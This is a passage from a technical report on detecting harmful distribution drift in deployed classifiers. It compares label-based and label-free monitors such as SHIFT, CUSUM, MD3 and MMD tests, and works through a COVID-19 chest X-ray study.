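SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, looks for subgroups where accuracy fell without testing thousands of them. The user first sets the smallest subgroup worth finding, such as 5% of cases, and the smallest loss of accuracy worth reporting. SHIFT then splits the labelled data from each setting, old and new, in half. On one half it trains models to predict how likely the classifier is to be wrong about each case in each setting. The cases with the largest predicted increase form a candidate subgroup, and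 SHIFT uses the other half to test whether accuracy fell there. Because the test data played no part in choosing the subgroup, the result needs no correction for the search. SHIFT tests separately for changes in the mix of inputs and for changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and it picks candidates differently for each test.

If either test finds a failing subgroup, SHIFT runs a second stage to find the reason. It calculates how accuracy would have changed if only one variable, or a small set of them, had shifted, and keeps the variable or set as a possible explanation unless the data contradict it. A small sample rules out few explanations, so it tends to leave a longer list.

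In one simulation, the change affected 7.8% of cases and overall accuracy fell by 0.5 points. SHIFT detected the failing subgroup in 56% of repeated runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether distributions differ. Singh and colleagues recommend setting the minimum subgroup size to at least 100 data points.

Their hospital example is more persuasive. A model trained at an academic hospital to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted was 6.1 points less accurate at a safety-net hospital, one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The input-mix test found a 15.4-point drop in a subgroup with 42% of the new patients. SHIFT's top candidate for the cause of both kinds of change was the number of emergency-department visits. Singh and colleagues then found that the two hospitals' records had supplied this number in different ways. After they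 corrected the discrepancy, the input-mix test no longer found a significant drop.

They also moved a model that predicts public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7 points. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730, and updating it only for the subgroup that SHIFT had found raised it to 0.748, though the two results have overlapping confidence intervals. Retraining for everyone also made the model worse for a different subgroup, which an operator could easily miss by checking only the overall AUC after a repair. Both examples compare places, but the method is the same for comparing two periods.

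### Watching errors as they arrive

When labels arrive continuously, the operator can monitor the stream of errors instead of comparing monthly samples. DDM (drift detection method) tracks the error rate and its standard deviation, and raises an alarm when their sum exceeds the lowest error rate so far plus three times the lowest standard deviation. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results, splits it in two and raises an alarm when the averages of the two parts differ by too much.

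CUSUM (cumulative sum), which comes from factory inspection in the 1950s, has a particularly simple update rule:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, p₀ is the normal error rate, and δ is a small tolerance. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold λ. With p₀ = 5% and δ = 1%, each error adds 0.94 to S and each correct prediction subtracts 0.06. If the error rate jumps to 30%, S grows by 0.24 per prediction on average and reaches a threshold of 25 after about 104 predictions.

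Suppose the jump affects only a category that makes up 4% of the stream. The overall error rate rises by one point, which the tolerance cancels exactly, so the sum has no upward trend and any alarm happens by chance. A separate CUSUM for that category would still need about 104 of its cases to detect the jump, or 2,600 cases of the whole stream. Running one detector per category also multiplies the false alarms, as before.

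Repeated checking causes a similar problem even with a single detector. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream that never changed and recomputed an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived. The bound was supposed to be wrong 10% of the time, but the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

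Their own method computes a lower bound on the error rate that holds at every moment simultaneously. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance chosen by the operator. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed level, however often the operator checks. In a test on distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points, only moving the digit to one side, arguably the mildest distortion to a human reader, was consistently harmful enough to set off the alarm.

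When the data drift gradually, the method behind this guarantee tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error hides a recent rise. If the error rate is 5% for ten months and then jumps to 25%, the average takes more than three months to pass 10%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a detector for such change points, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in error.

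*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second model to label unlabelled cases, to reduce the number of true labels needed. The method calculates the error rate with these stand-in labels, then corrects it by the average gap between the results from true and stand-in labels on a small set of properly labelled cases. The estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, but a poor model saves fewer labels.

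In Zhang and colleagues' image test, the error rate became unacceptable at step 600. A monitor using one true label and 15 stand-in labels per step raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 using the true labels alone. A monitor that used no true labels gave no alarm. For a language model answering questions, adding stand-in labels cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220. These improvements are modest, and by default Zhang and colleagues allowed a fairly generous 25% chance of a false alarm.

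### When the classifier adapts before the alarm

All of these detectors need errors to persist long enough for evidence to build up. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) show in *The Blind Spot Paradox* that a classifier that learns from every new label can recover before the alarm goes off. They studied an adaptive random forest, in which ten decision trees vote on each case. Each tree updates after every label and has an internal ADWIN detector that can trigger its replacement. A separate CUSUM monitor tracked the forest's errors.

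In simulated data, the researchers suddenly moved the boundary between two classes, which raised the error rate by 2 to 50 percentage points. With a threshold of 25, the monitor detected none of the shifts that raised the error rate by less than 11 points. It detected 92% of those near 33 points, but only 4% of those at 50 points. Larger shifts made the forest adapt faster. The CUSUM's peak averaged about 33 for increases of 19 to 25 points, but only 19 for an increase of 50 points.

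Replacing trees contributed little to the recovery. Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with parts of the forest's learning switched off, and attributed 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors to ordinary updates within the existing trees. The first replacement accounted for only 0.71%, but it affected detection when the sum was close to the threshold. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 33 points, the monitor detected 49 of 100 shifts with all replacements blocked, 18 with only the first allowed, and none when the forest ran normally.

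On simulated financial data, a monitor closely related to CUSUM detected none of 1,080 changes when applied to the adaptive forest's errors, but 932 when applied to a single tree with no drift response. With the adaptive forest, ADWIN as the outside monitor detected 1,063, because it compares recent averages and doesn't need evidence to accumulate for long. But ADWIN has to check every case. At the default setting of a popular software library, which checks one case in 32, it missed more than half of the largest shifts in the boundary experiment.

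Lowering the CUSUM threshold to 8 made detection reliable for jumps above 15 points, but it would cause too many false alarms on noisy data. On a real stream of insect sensor recordings, the adaptive forest had the opposite problem, producing 86 alarms for one true change, while the single tree produced 7. Removing the forest's drift response restored detection in the simulations but left the forest about 24 points less accurate after the largest shift.

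A missed alarm does limited harm if the classifier has recovered, but the operator doesn't learn that the world has changed, which may matter for anything else that depends on the old pattern. The experiments assume that each correct label arrives before the next prediction. Few of the classifiers in this report get labels anywhere near that quickly, so this kind of missed alarm is mainly a risk for systems with rapid feedback, such as advertising systems that learn from clicks.

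### Categories that nobody has defined

Measuring accuracy by category requires a record of each case's category. DriftInspector fixes its list of subgroups during training and leaves out any combination below the minimum size, so a kind of case that first appears after launch has no subgroup of its own. SHIFT can form new subgroups, but only from recorded features. Its input-mix test also requires new cases to resemble some of the old ones. Singh and colleagues suggest leaving out those that don't, which would exclude anything entirely new.

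Measuring accuracy by category is harder for images and text, because most of them arrive without useful attributes. The CelebA dataset has 40 annotations per photograph, but few deployed systems have anything comparable. A set of chest X-rays labelled in 2018 could not include a category for COVID-19, so a table of accuracy by disease would have no row for it.

Errors on an undefined category count towards the overall error rate if reviewers label them correctly, but they may be too few to change it noticeably. A simple precaution is for reviewers to describe each missed case in a few words. Three missed scams in a sample of 8,000 low-scoring posts are weak statistical evidence, but if all three promote the same new investment scheme, a person reading the notes will probably notice.

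## Measuring class overlap and detecting change without labels

True labels are slow and expensive to obtain, so operators also look for warning signs in the data. They can track how many inputs fall close to the threshold, test whether new data differ from old, or estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Each method works for only some kinds of drift.

### Measures of class overlap

Class overlap is the extent to which members of different classes have similar values for the features or scores a classifier uses. It can occur along a single score or across hundreds of dimensions, as in the embeddings (internal lists of numbers) that a language model computes for prompts.

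The Fisher discriminant ratio divides the squared distance between the class means by the sum of the class variances:

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The silhouette score works case by case. If a is a case's average distance to the other members of its own class, and b is its average distance to members of the other class, then its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A case's silhouette score is close to 1 if the case lies deep inside its own class and negative if it lies closer to the other class. The score for a data set is the average over all cases.

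A cruder measure counts the cases that are nearer the wrong class centre, meaning that they lie closer to the mean of the other class than to the mean of their own:

wrong-centre share = (cases with |x − μ_other| < |x − μ_own|) / (all cases)

Margin density ignores the classes and looks only at the threshold t. It is the share of inputs whose score lies within a chosen distance w of it:

margin density = (inputs with |x − t| ≤ w) / (all inputs)

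In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, the class means moved from ±2 to ±1 while the standard deviation within each class rose from 1 to 2. The mean and variance of all scores stayed the same, but all four overlap measures changed considerably.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher ratio | 8 | 0.5 |
| Silhouette score | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Share nearer the wrong centre | 2.3% | 30.9% |
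| Share of scores within 0.5 of the threshold | 6.1% | 17.5% |

The share nearer the wrong centre equals the error rate here because the threshold lies halfway between the two centres.

The Fisher ratio, the silhouette score and the wrong-centre share all require true labels. If an operator computes them from the classifier's predictions instead, the classes will look separated even when they overlap, because the threshold puts every high score in one class and every low score in the other. With predicted labels, the wrong-centre share in the example would be exactly zero both before and after the change, and the Fisher ratio would fall only from 8.7 to 3.6. The ratio would still be 3.5 if the true classes overlapped completely and the classifier did no better than chance.

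An operator who has true labels can count errors directly, so these three measures are mainly useful for diagnosis. If all scores rise by 1, the class means move to +3 and −1, and the standard deviation stays at 1. The error rate climbs from 2.3% to 8.0%, but the Fisher ratio stays at 8 because the classes are as far apart as before. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 returns the error rate to 2.3%. If the Fisher ratio instead drops to 0.5, no threshold gets the error rate below 31%, and the operator needs a better classifier or better inputs.

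### Margin density as an alarm

Margin density doesn't require labels, and Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) built a drift detector called MD3 around it in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*. For a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, the margin is the region where |w·x + b| ≤ 1. Decision trees have no such region, so Sethi and Kantardzic train a group of them on random subsets of the features. An input is inside the margin if the group's average probabilities for the two classes differ by 0.5 or less.

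MD3 updates its estimate with each input:

MDₜ = λMDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Sₜ

Here Sₜ is 1 if the latest input falls inside the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ = (N − 1)/N, where N sets how many recent inputs dominate the average. If the estimate moves more than a set number of standard deviations from its reference value, in either direction, MD3 requests N labels. It retrains the classifier only if those labels confirm a significant fall in accuracy.

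Sethi and Kantardzic first tried the measure on simulated points with two features. They compared it with the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ without using the classifier. The table gives their results for the support vector machine, with the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Change in the inputs | Error rate | Margin density | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
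| One feature drifts across the boundary | +19 points | +43 points | 0.33 |
| Points move away from the boundary | 0 | −4 points | 0.58 |
| Points move towards the boundary | +5 points | +42 points | 0.58 |
| Points leave a crowded boundary | +41 points | −72 points | 0.82 |
| All features drift at once | +50 points | −5 points | 0.69 |

Points that move away from the decision boundary are harmless, but the Hellinger distance is the same whether points move away from the boundary or towards it. Margin density distinguishes the two. The drop of 72 points explains why MD3 reacts to falls in margin density as well as rises.

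When all the features drifted at once, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points but margin density barely changed, because the data points ended up far from the boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drift rare in practice and suggest leaving it to detectors designed for novel inputs. But a milder form seems quite likely in content filtering. The new scams in the earlier sampling example all scored about 0.05, so they would also be far from the margin.

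Margin density also barely changes once overlap is severe. If the two classes in the earlier example merged completely, with the overall variance still at 5, the error rate would rise from 31% to 50%, but the share of scores within 0.5 of the threshold would rise only from 17.5% to 17.7%.

In six public data sets, Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled the most informative quarter of the features for one class halfway through each stream. In the Adult census data, this cut accuracy from 85% to 59%. Both versions of MD3 detected the drift in all six data sets, with significantly fewer false alarms than a detector based on the Hellinger distance.

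### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test compares a reference sample with a recent one and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large if both came from the same distribution. For a single number, such as a score, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

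where F(z) is the share of values at or below z. In the example of overlapping classes, this gap is about 0.097. With 1,000 scores in each sample, any gap above 0.061 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would nearly always detect the change that the mean and variance hide. With 200 in each, the gap has to exceed 0.136, and the test would usually miss it.

Images and texts have too many dimensions for a cumulative distribution to be practical. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares pairs of cases instead. It uses a similarity function, typically

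k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for distant ones, with σ often set to the median distance between cases. The statistic is

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new one, on average, as much as it resembles another old one, so the terms in the statistic cancel apart from noise. To find out how large the statistic can get by chance, the program pools the samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates it each time.

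An operator can run either test on the raw inputs, on the network's internal representation of each input, or on its outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced black-box shift detection in 2018, which tests only the outputs and has a guarantee for base-rate shifts. With two classes, if recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, a change in the base rate always changes the flag rate unless the two fixed rates are equal, in which case the classifier is useless. With more classes, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which means that no two different mixes of true classes produce the same mix of predictions. The guarantee no longer holds if members of a class start to look different, because false alarms can then replace correct flags without changing the flag rate.

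In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested how well these methods work when that assumption fails. They took small colour photographs and images of handwritten digits, then added noise, rotated or enlarged the images, made changes designed to fool the classifier, or removed images of one class. The most successful method applied a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the classifier's probability for each class, with a Bonferroni correction.

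| Share of shifts detected | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The averages hide large differences. With 1,000 images, the tests on class probabilities detected 84% of shifts that altered every image, but only 54% of those that altered a tenth of the images. They detected only 40% of shifts made by removing images of one class, which is the kind of shift the method's guarantee applies to. The guarantee covers a difference between whole distributions, but does not specify how many images a test needs to detect it.

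Some of the shifts were harmless. One data set contains photographs of 100 objects from every side. When the old sample showed the objects from one half of the viewing angles and the new sample from the other half, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long treated as randomly split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The shift was highly significant (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) but had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

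### Estimating accuracy without new labels

An accuracy estimate would be more useful than an alarm, but any estimate made without new labels depends on an assumption about the drift. Garg and colleagues describe what an operator can estimate under the two standard assumptions. In an input-mix shift, the operator can recalculate the error rate on old labelled examples, weighting each by P_new(x)/P_old(x) so that kinds of input that have become more common count for more. This works only if every kind of new input also occurred in the old data. In a base-rate shift, the weights are P_new(y)/P_old(y), and the operator can work out the new class shares from the classifier's outputs. The same unlabelled data can fit both assumptions, and the estimated error rate can then depend on which one the operator chooses, as in the earlier spam-filter example.

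Some methods instead fit a line relating a measure of shift to the loss of accuracy, which requires labelled data from several earlier shifts. Garg and colleagues found that the line can differ greatly between kinds of shift, and that the approach failed on one real-world data set.

Their own method, average thresholded confidence, described earlier, predicts accuracy from the share of new examples above a confidence cut-off. For a classifier with two classes, the share below the cut-off is the margin density, with the margin's width chosen so that the density on the old data equals the old error rate. The method fails in the example of overlapping classes because the margin extends only 0.21 on either side of the decision threshold, and most of the misclassified scores fall outside it.

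Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind developed by Amoukou and colleagues. The second model's estimates are noisy, so the method uses them only to pick out cases where the error is probably high. It uses labelled data to choose one cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error, to find as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong selections below a limit. After deployment, it tracks the share of cases above the predicted-error cut-off and raises an alarm when that share rises, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The method assumes that the error predictor is reasonably good and that the cases it learned to recognise as difficult remain so. A boundary shift that leaves the inputs unchanged violates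 the second assumption without affecting the monitored share.

### Changing the representation but not the outputs

Badea and colleagues wanted to know whether an alarm responds to something that affects the classifier or merely to something that has changed. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR, and applied both to images from a third collection. Each network turns an image into 1,024 numbers, and its final layer calculates every output as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

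z = Wh + b

where h is the representation and W holds the weights. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and no output moves. Such changes are plentiful. The released models have 18 outputs, seven of which have weights so close to zero that they are effectively dead. The remaining weights respond to only 11 independent directions, which leaves 1,013 dimensions in which the representation can move without affecting any output.

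The researchers added changes of this kind to the representations of 2,000 images, at three sizes in each model. No output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. They then ran two MMD monitors, one on the representation, compressed to 64 dimensions, and one on the five outputs under study. Each compared 200 altered images with 200 unaltered ones at the 5% level. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six interventions, and the output monitor raised none. The changes' MMD values fell within the range that ordinary image alterations produced, so the changes were not unrealistically large.

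The compression also created a blind spot. When the researchers moved the representation in a direction outside the 64 dimensions it kept, the representation monitor also raised no alarms in six attempts. That change was harmless too, but a harmful change could also fall outside those dimensions and be missed.

They also tested 30 more familiar alterations, ten kinds at three strengths each: brightness, contrast, gamma (a nonlinear change in brightness), noise, blur, rotation, lower resolution, a blocked central area, darkened edges, and a mixture of brightness, blur and noise. With two classifiers, this gave 60 results. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of them and the output monitor in 52%. At the mildest strength, the rates were 90% and 45%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised false alarms in one or two of every 30 tests with each classifier.

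The geometry of the representation partly explains the gap. In a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the representation was in directions that could not affect the five outputs. The other 13% was still about 26 times as much as a randomly oriented change would have put into the directions that matter, so image alterations do tend to affect the outputs.

Badea and colleagues mainly measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). They tested whether each monitoring signal could predict how much an alteration would worsen this score. For each signal, they fitted a simple regression on nine kinds of alteration in one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other classifier. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that always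 predicted the average harm.

| Signal | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Shift in mean output probabilities | 0.0068 |
| Shift in mean raw outputs (before conversion to probabilities) | 0.0104 |
| Benchmark: average harm | 0.0148 |
| Shift in mean representation | 0.0153 |
| Share of cases selected by the learned error predictor | 0.0155 |
| MMD of the representation | 0.0164 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only three signals beat both this benchmark and a second one based on the strength of the alteration. They were the two at the top of the table and the MMD of the probabilities, all computed from the classifier's outputs. The representation monitor, which had raised an alarm for nearly everything, predicted harm no better than a constant. The learned error predictor explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error between images, too little for a fair test, and Badea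 and colleagues don't treat its result as evidence against Amoukou and colleagues' method.

Measuring harm as a loss of AUC reversed the ranking. The MMD of the representation then had the smallest prediction error, 0.57 times the benchmark's, while the error for the shift in mean probabilities was 1.63 times the benchmark's. The strong result for probabilities on the Brier score is therefore less impressive than it looks, since the score is calculated from those probabilities. In 22 of the 60 results, the alteration improved calibration.

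Both classifiers were weak. Before starting, the researchers had set a minimum average AUC of 0.75 on the new images, but the classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol didn't cover both failing. The researchers kept them, disclosed the decision and limited their claims. The weakness can't affect the six interventions, which depend only on algebra, but it could change the harm rankings.

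An exploratory repeat used two other networks with AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The representation monitor again detected all six harmless interventions and the output monitor none. The shift in mean probabilities again predicted Brier harm best, but this time the representation signals also beat the benchmark. The researchers then made six deliberate shifts to the outputs of these two networks. The output monitor detected the four larger shifts, and the representation monitor detected none. In the original pair, the representation monitor had detected 83% of such shifts and the output monitor 50%, so neither monitor is always more sensitive. All the alterations were artificial, and none of the classifiers was in clinical use.

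### Falling precision without a reliable alarm

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, produced harm without a useful alarm, the reverse of Badea and colleagues' result. They used a mental health survey of technology workers to train a classifier to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. They then fitted a causal model to the survey and used it to produce artificial respondents. The model is a set of equations that generates each answer from the answers that influence it.

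In their scenario, people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek treatment, perhaps because they try to help themselves. The researchers weakened only the link between work interference and treatment-seeking in their model, in 20 steps, by up to 50%. The distribution of the classifier's inputs stayed the same, so this was a pure boundary shift. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and overall accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

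Lafrance and colleagues applied three kinds of monitor to the inputs. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the three most influential features found no significant change at any step. A monitor that compresses the inputs and measures how well it can reconstruct them also raised no alarm. The third monitor calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, for each of the 22 features and raised an alarm if any exceeded 0.1. It raised alarms at 14 of the 21 points measured, starting when the link had weakened by only 5% and precision was still 0.78. They attribute these alarms to sampling noise because the alarms were unrelated to the size of the drift. An operator would probably have learned to ignore them well before precision fell.

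Using true labels to monitor precision worked only if the labels arrived quickly. At 300 cases a day, the simulated decline lasted about a month. A monitor set to detect a drop of more than five points raised its first alarm at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with labels a week late. With labels a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. In practice, it can take months to learn whether somebody has sought treatment.

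### Alerts from genuine recordings

An input monitor can also decide case by case whether to trust the classifier. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, built one for classifiers that distinguish genuine recordings from synthetic speech. For each class c in the training data, the monitor stores the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the detector's internal representations. It then measures how far a new recording z is from each class with the Mahalanobis distance,

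d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

which counts a deviation for more in directions where the training data vary little. Σ here is a smoothed version of the measured covariance, because some directions vary so little that they would otherwise dominate the distance. A recording is close to a class if its distance is within the range that covers 95% of that class's training examples. The monitor trusts the detector if the recording is close to exactly one class. If it is close to both or to neither, the monitor sends it for review.

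The researchers tested four detectors, two trained on a 2019 benchmark and two on its more varied successor, ASVspoof 5. The detectors trained on the 2019 data produced alerts for 18% and 21% of that benchmark's test recordings, and for 76% and 58% of recordings from more realistic settings. The detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 produced alerts for 78% and 81% of that benchmark's test recordings. Many of these alerts were for genuine speech, presumably because the benchmark uses many different audio codecs and recording conditions. A rise in alerts could therefore result from new deepfakes or from a change in how genuine speech is recorded or transmitted, such as the use of new telephones.

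The monitor greatly reduced the proportion of deepfakes that the system accepted automatically, but the reduction is only meaningful alongside the alert rate. On the 2019 benchmark, one detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59% of deepfakes without the monitor and 0.15% with it. However, the monitor sent 99.7% of all recordings for review, and sending the same proportion at random would have cut the figure to about 0.2%. The monitor did better on the realistic recordings, where it reduced the proportion of deepfakes accepted by the other ASVspoof 5 detector from 62% to 0.02% while sending 80% of recordings for review. Sending 80% at random would have left about 13%.

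The opposite error is harder to catch. When the two detectors trained on the 2019 data processed ASVspoof 5, the monitor marked their decisions as reliable on 3.7% and 3.4% of recordings that they had classified wrongly. Nearly all of these were genuine recordings that the detectors had labeled fake. All the tests used existing benchmarks, with no live system or human reviewers.

### What an alarm justifies, and what silence does

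An alarm from a two-sample test justifies an investigation, and the kind of alarm suggests where to start. If a hospital's monitor finds a change in the representations but not the outputs, Badea and colleagues recommend checking the scanners, the image processing and the routing of images. They would recalibrate the classifier or return to an earlier version only if the outputs, delayed labels or a rule agreed in advance supported it. A change in the outputs is stronger grounds for concern, but a base-rate shift also changes the outputs and may leave recall unchanged.

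The quickest way to tell whether a change is harmful is to label the inputs most affected by it. Rabanser and colleagues train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then have someone label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift is harmful. In their experiments, this took between a hundredth and a thousandth of the labels needed for the whole sample. The labels cover only the unusual inputs, so the operator still has to work out how common those are.

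The absence of an alarm shows only that the monitored quantity probably hasn't changed by more than the test can detect at that sample size. If a category making up 2% of a stream changes completely, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap in the scores can't exceed 0.02, and a gap that small is significant at the 5% level only with about 9,200 cases in each sample. A weekly test on 1,000 cases would almost certainly miss it, even if the classifier now got every case in that category wrong.

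No sample of unlabelled data is large enough to reveal a pure boundary shift, so a system that requests labels only after an alarm can miss it. MD3 never requests labels after such a shift because margin density doesn't change, and the classifier can keep making the new errors indefinitely. Operators therefore have to keep labelling a random sample of cases even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

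## A chest X-ray classifier in the first wave of COVID-19

Researchers usually test drift detectors on artificial changes, because they rarely know when a real one began. COVID-19 is an exception, because in March 2020 it changed both the patients who had chest X-rays and the images themselves. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared how a classifier's accuracy figures and a test on unlabelled data responded to the pandemic's arrival.

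The images came from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Kore and colleagues began with 527,887 images and kept 239,235 frontal views of 78,542 patients, taken between January 2016 and December 2020. They took a network trained on a public collection of X-rays and trained it further on 10,000 of the hospitals' own scans from the first half of 2016. The network scored each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers ran it on stored images, not in clinical use, so the study reconstructs what monitoring would have shown.

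### A flat average and a delayed alarm

In March 2020, hazy or dense patches in both lungs quickly went from uncommon to frequent, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Kore and colleagues write that both changes were obvious to human radiologists.

At each step, the researchers drew 500 images from a 30-day period and compared them with 500 from an earlier one, leaving 30 days between the two. When the hospitals took too few X-rays, as they did early in the pandemic, the researchers lengthened the period until they had 500. They measured accuracy with the macro-average AUC, which is the mean of the AUCs for each finding. For their main drift test, they joined the classifier's 14 outputs to 512 numbers describing the image and compared the two periods with MMD, the two-sample test described earlier. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as drift.

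The AUC barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. The combined test detected the disease's arrival and the end of the first wave, both after a delay.

The design explains part of the delay, since a 30-day period that spans the change still includes many patients from before it. The reference period also moves forward in time, so a few months into a lasting change, both samples reflect it and the alarm stops, whether or not anyone has dealt with the cause.

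Kore and colleagues did not correct the p-values for repeated testing. A monthly test at the 5% level from 2017 to 2020 would produce two or three false alarms on average even if nothing changed. An alarm that coincides with a pandemic is probably genuine, but an operator who did not know about the pandemic would have had to distinguish it from the false alarms.

### Artificial changes in the patient mix

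The researchers also created drift by adding patients from one group to a sample of 4,000 images. A "5% increase" in young patients means that 95% of the new sample came from the usual mix and the other 5% came only from young patients. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 or in inpatients had to reach 30% before the test detected it. The macro-average AUC stayed fairly stable in most of these experiments.

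Part of the difference between the age groups is arithmetic. If a group makes up a share p of patients, an increase of e raises its share by e(1 − p). Patients aged 18 to 35 were 6% of the population, so a 5% increase raised their share by 4.7 percentage points, to 10.7%. Patients over 65 were 62%, so a 30% increase raised their share by 11.4 points, to 73.4%. The gap in sensitivity is therefore smaller than the figures of 5% and 30% suggest.

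The rest probably depends on how distinctive each group's X-rays are. The distance that MMD estimates is proportional to e(1 − p) times the distance between the group and everybody else. Kore and colleagues first suspected that rare groups were easier to detect, but inpatients, at 57% of the population, were easier to detect than outpatients, at 19%. By the formula, the same increase changes the outpatients' share almost twice as much, so inpatients' X-rays must differ from everybody else's by at least roughly twice as much as outpatients' do. The researchers leave the cause open, but point out that a monitor more sensitive to changes in some patient groups than in others could be unfair.

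Detecting drift also depended on sample size. When the researchers added male patients to samples of 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even with a 50% increase. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 at a 40% increase, which would take a population from half male to 70% male. The COVID-19 test detected drift with only 500 images per sample, so the pandemic must have altered the data far more than such a change in sex ratio would.

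The study's 239,235 images average about 131 a day, so even this high-volume hospital system would need a month to collect one sample of 4,000. A small hospital might need most of a year.

### How the averages stayed level

In another experiment, Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site. The aggregate scores all changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores for single diseases changed more. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

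F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging over diseases dilutes a change in any one of them. Each of the 14 findings has a weight of 1/14, so if the AUC for one falls from 0.85 to 0.70, the macro-average falls by only about 0.01. An equal improvement in another finding cancels that drop. Unlike overall accuracy, a macro-average does not give a finding more weight when it becomes more common, but fixed weights do not prevent this dilution or cancellation.

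A statistic that combines different types of error can also hide a shift from one type to another. Suppose 100 patients have a finding, and the classifier catches 60 of them with 15 false alarms. Precision is 80%, recall is 60% and F1 is 69%. If it later catches 80 with 53 false alarms, precision is 60%, recall is 80% and F1 is still 69%. The classifier now misses half as many patients but raises more than three times as many false alarms. A uniform rise in scores could cause this shift, and it would also leave the AUC unchanged.

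Kore and colleagues found that averaged AUC and F1, which combine types of error and then diseases, were the least useful for detecting drift. Averaged precision, recall and Brier score were more sensitive to some shifts, and scores for single diseases were the most sensitive.

The scores for individual findings are also very noisy. In a sample of 500, a finding present in 2% of images has ten positive cases, and an AUC of 0.85 then has a standard error of about 0.08. A fall to 0.70 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. When the classifier predicted too few positive or negative cases of a disease, the researchers left that disease out of the performance measures, so a rare condition could be missing from the average.

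A fixed sampling plan can also keep a measured average steady while the true error rate rises. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital whose patients are 90% male and whose reviewers check alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month. The reviewers find 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the population becomes 90% female and the reviewers keep their quotas, they will still measure 9%, although about 19% of alerts are now wrong. (Kore and colleagues print 9.8% and 23%, which don't match their counts.) A drift test on the inputs would be useful here even with perfect labels, because it would prompt the reviewers to change the quotas.

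### A disease with no label

COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUC did not measure failures to recognise it. If an infected patient had patches in the lungs, a high score for lung opacity counted as correct, even if the classifier could not tell COVID-19 from another pneumonia.

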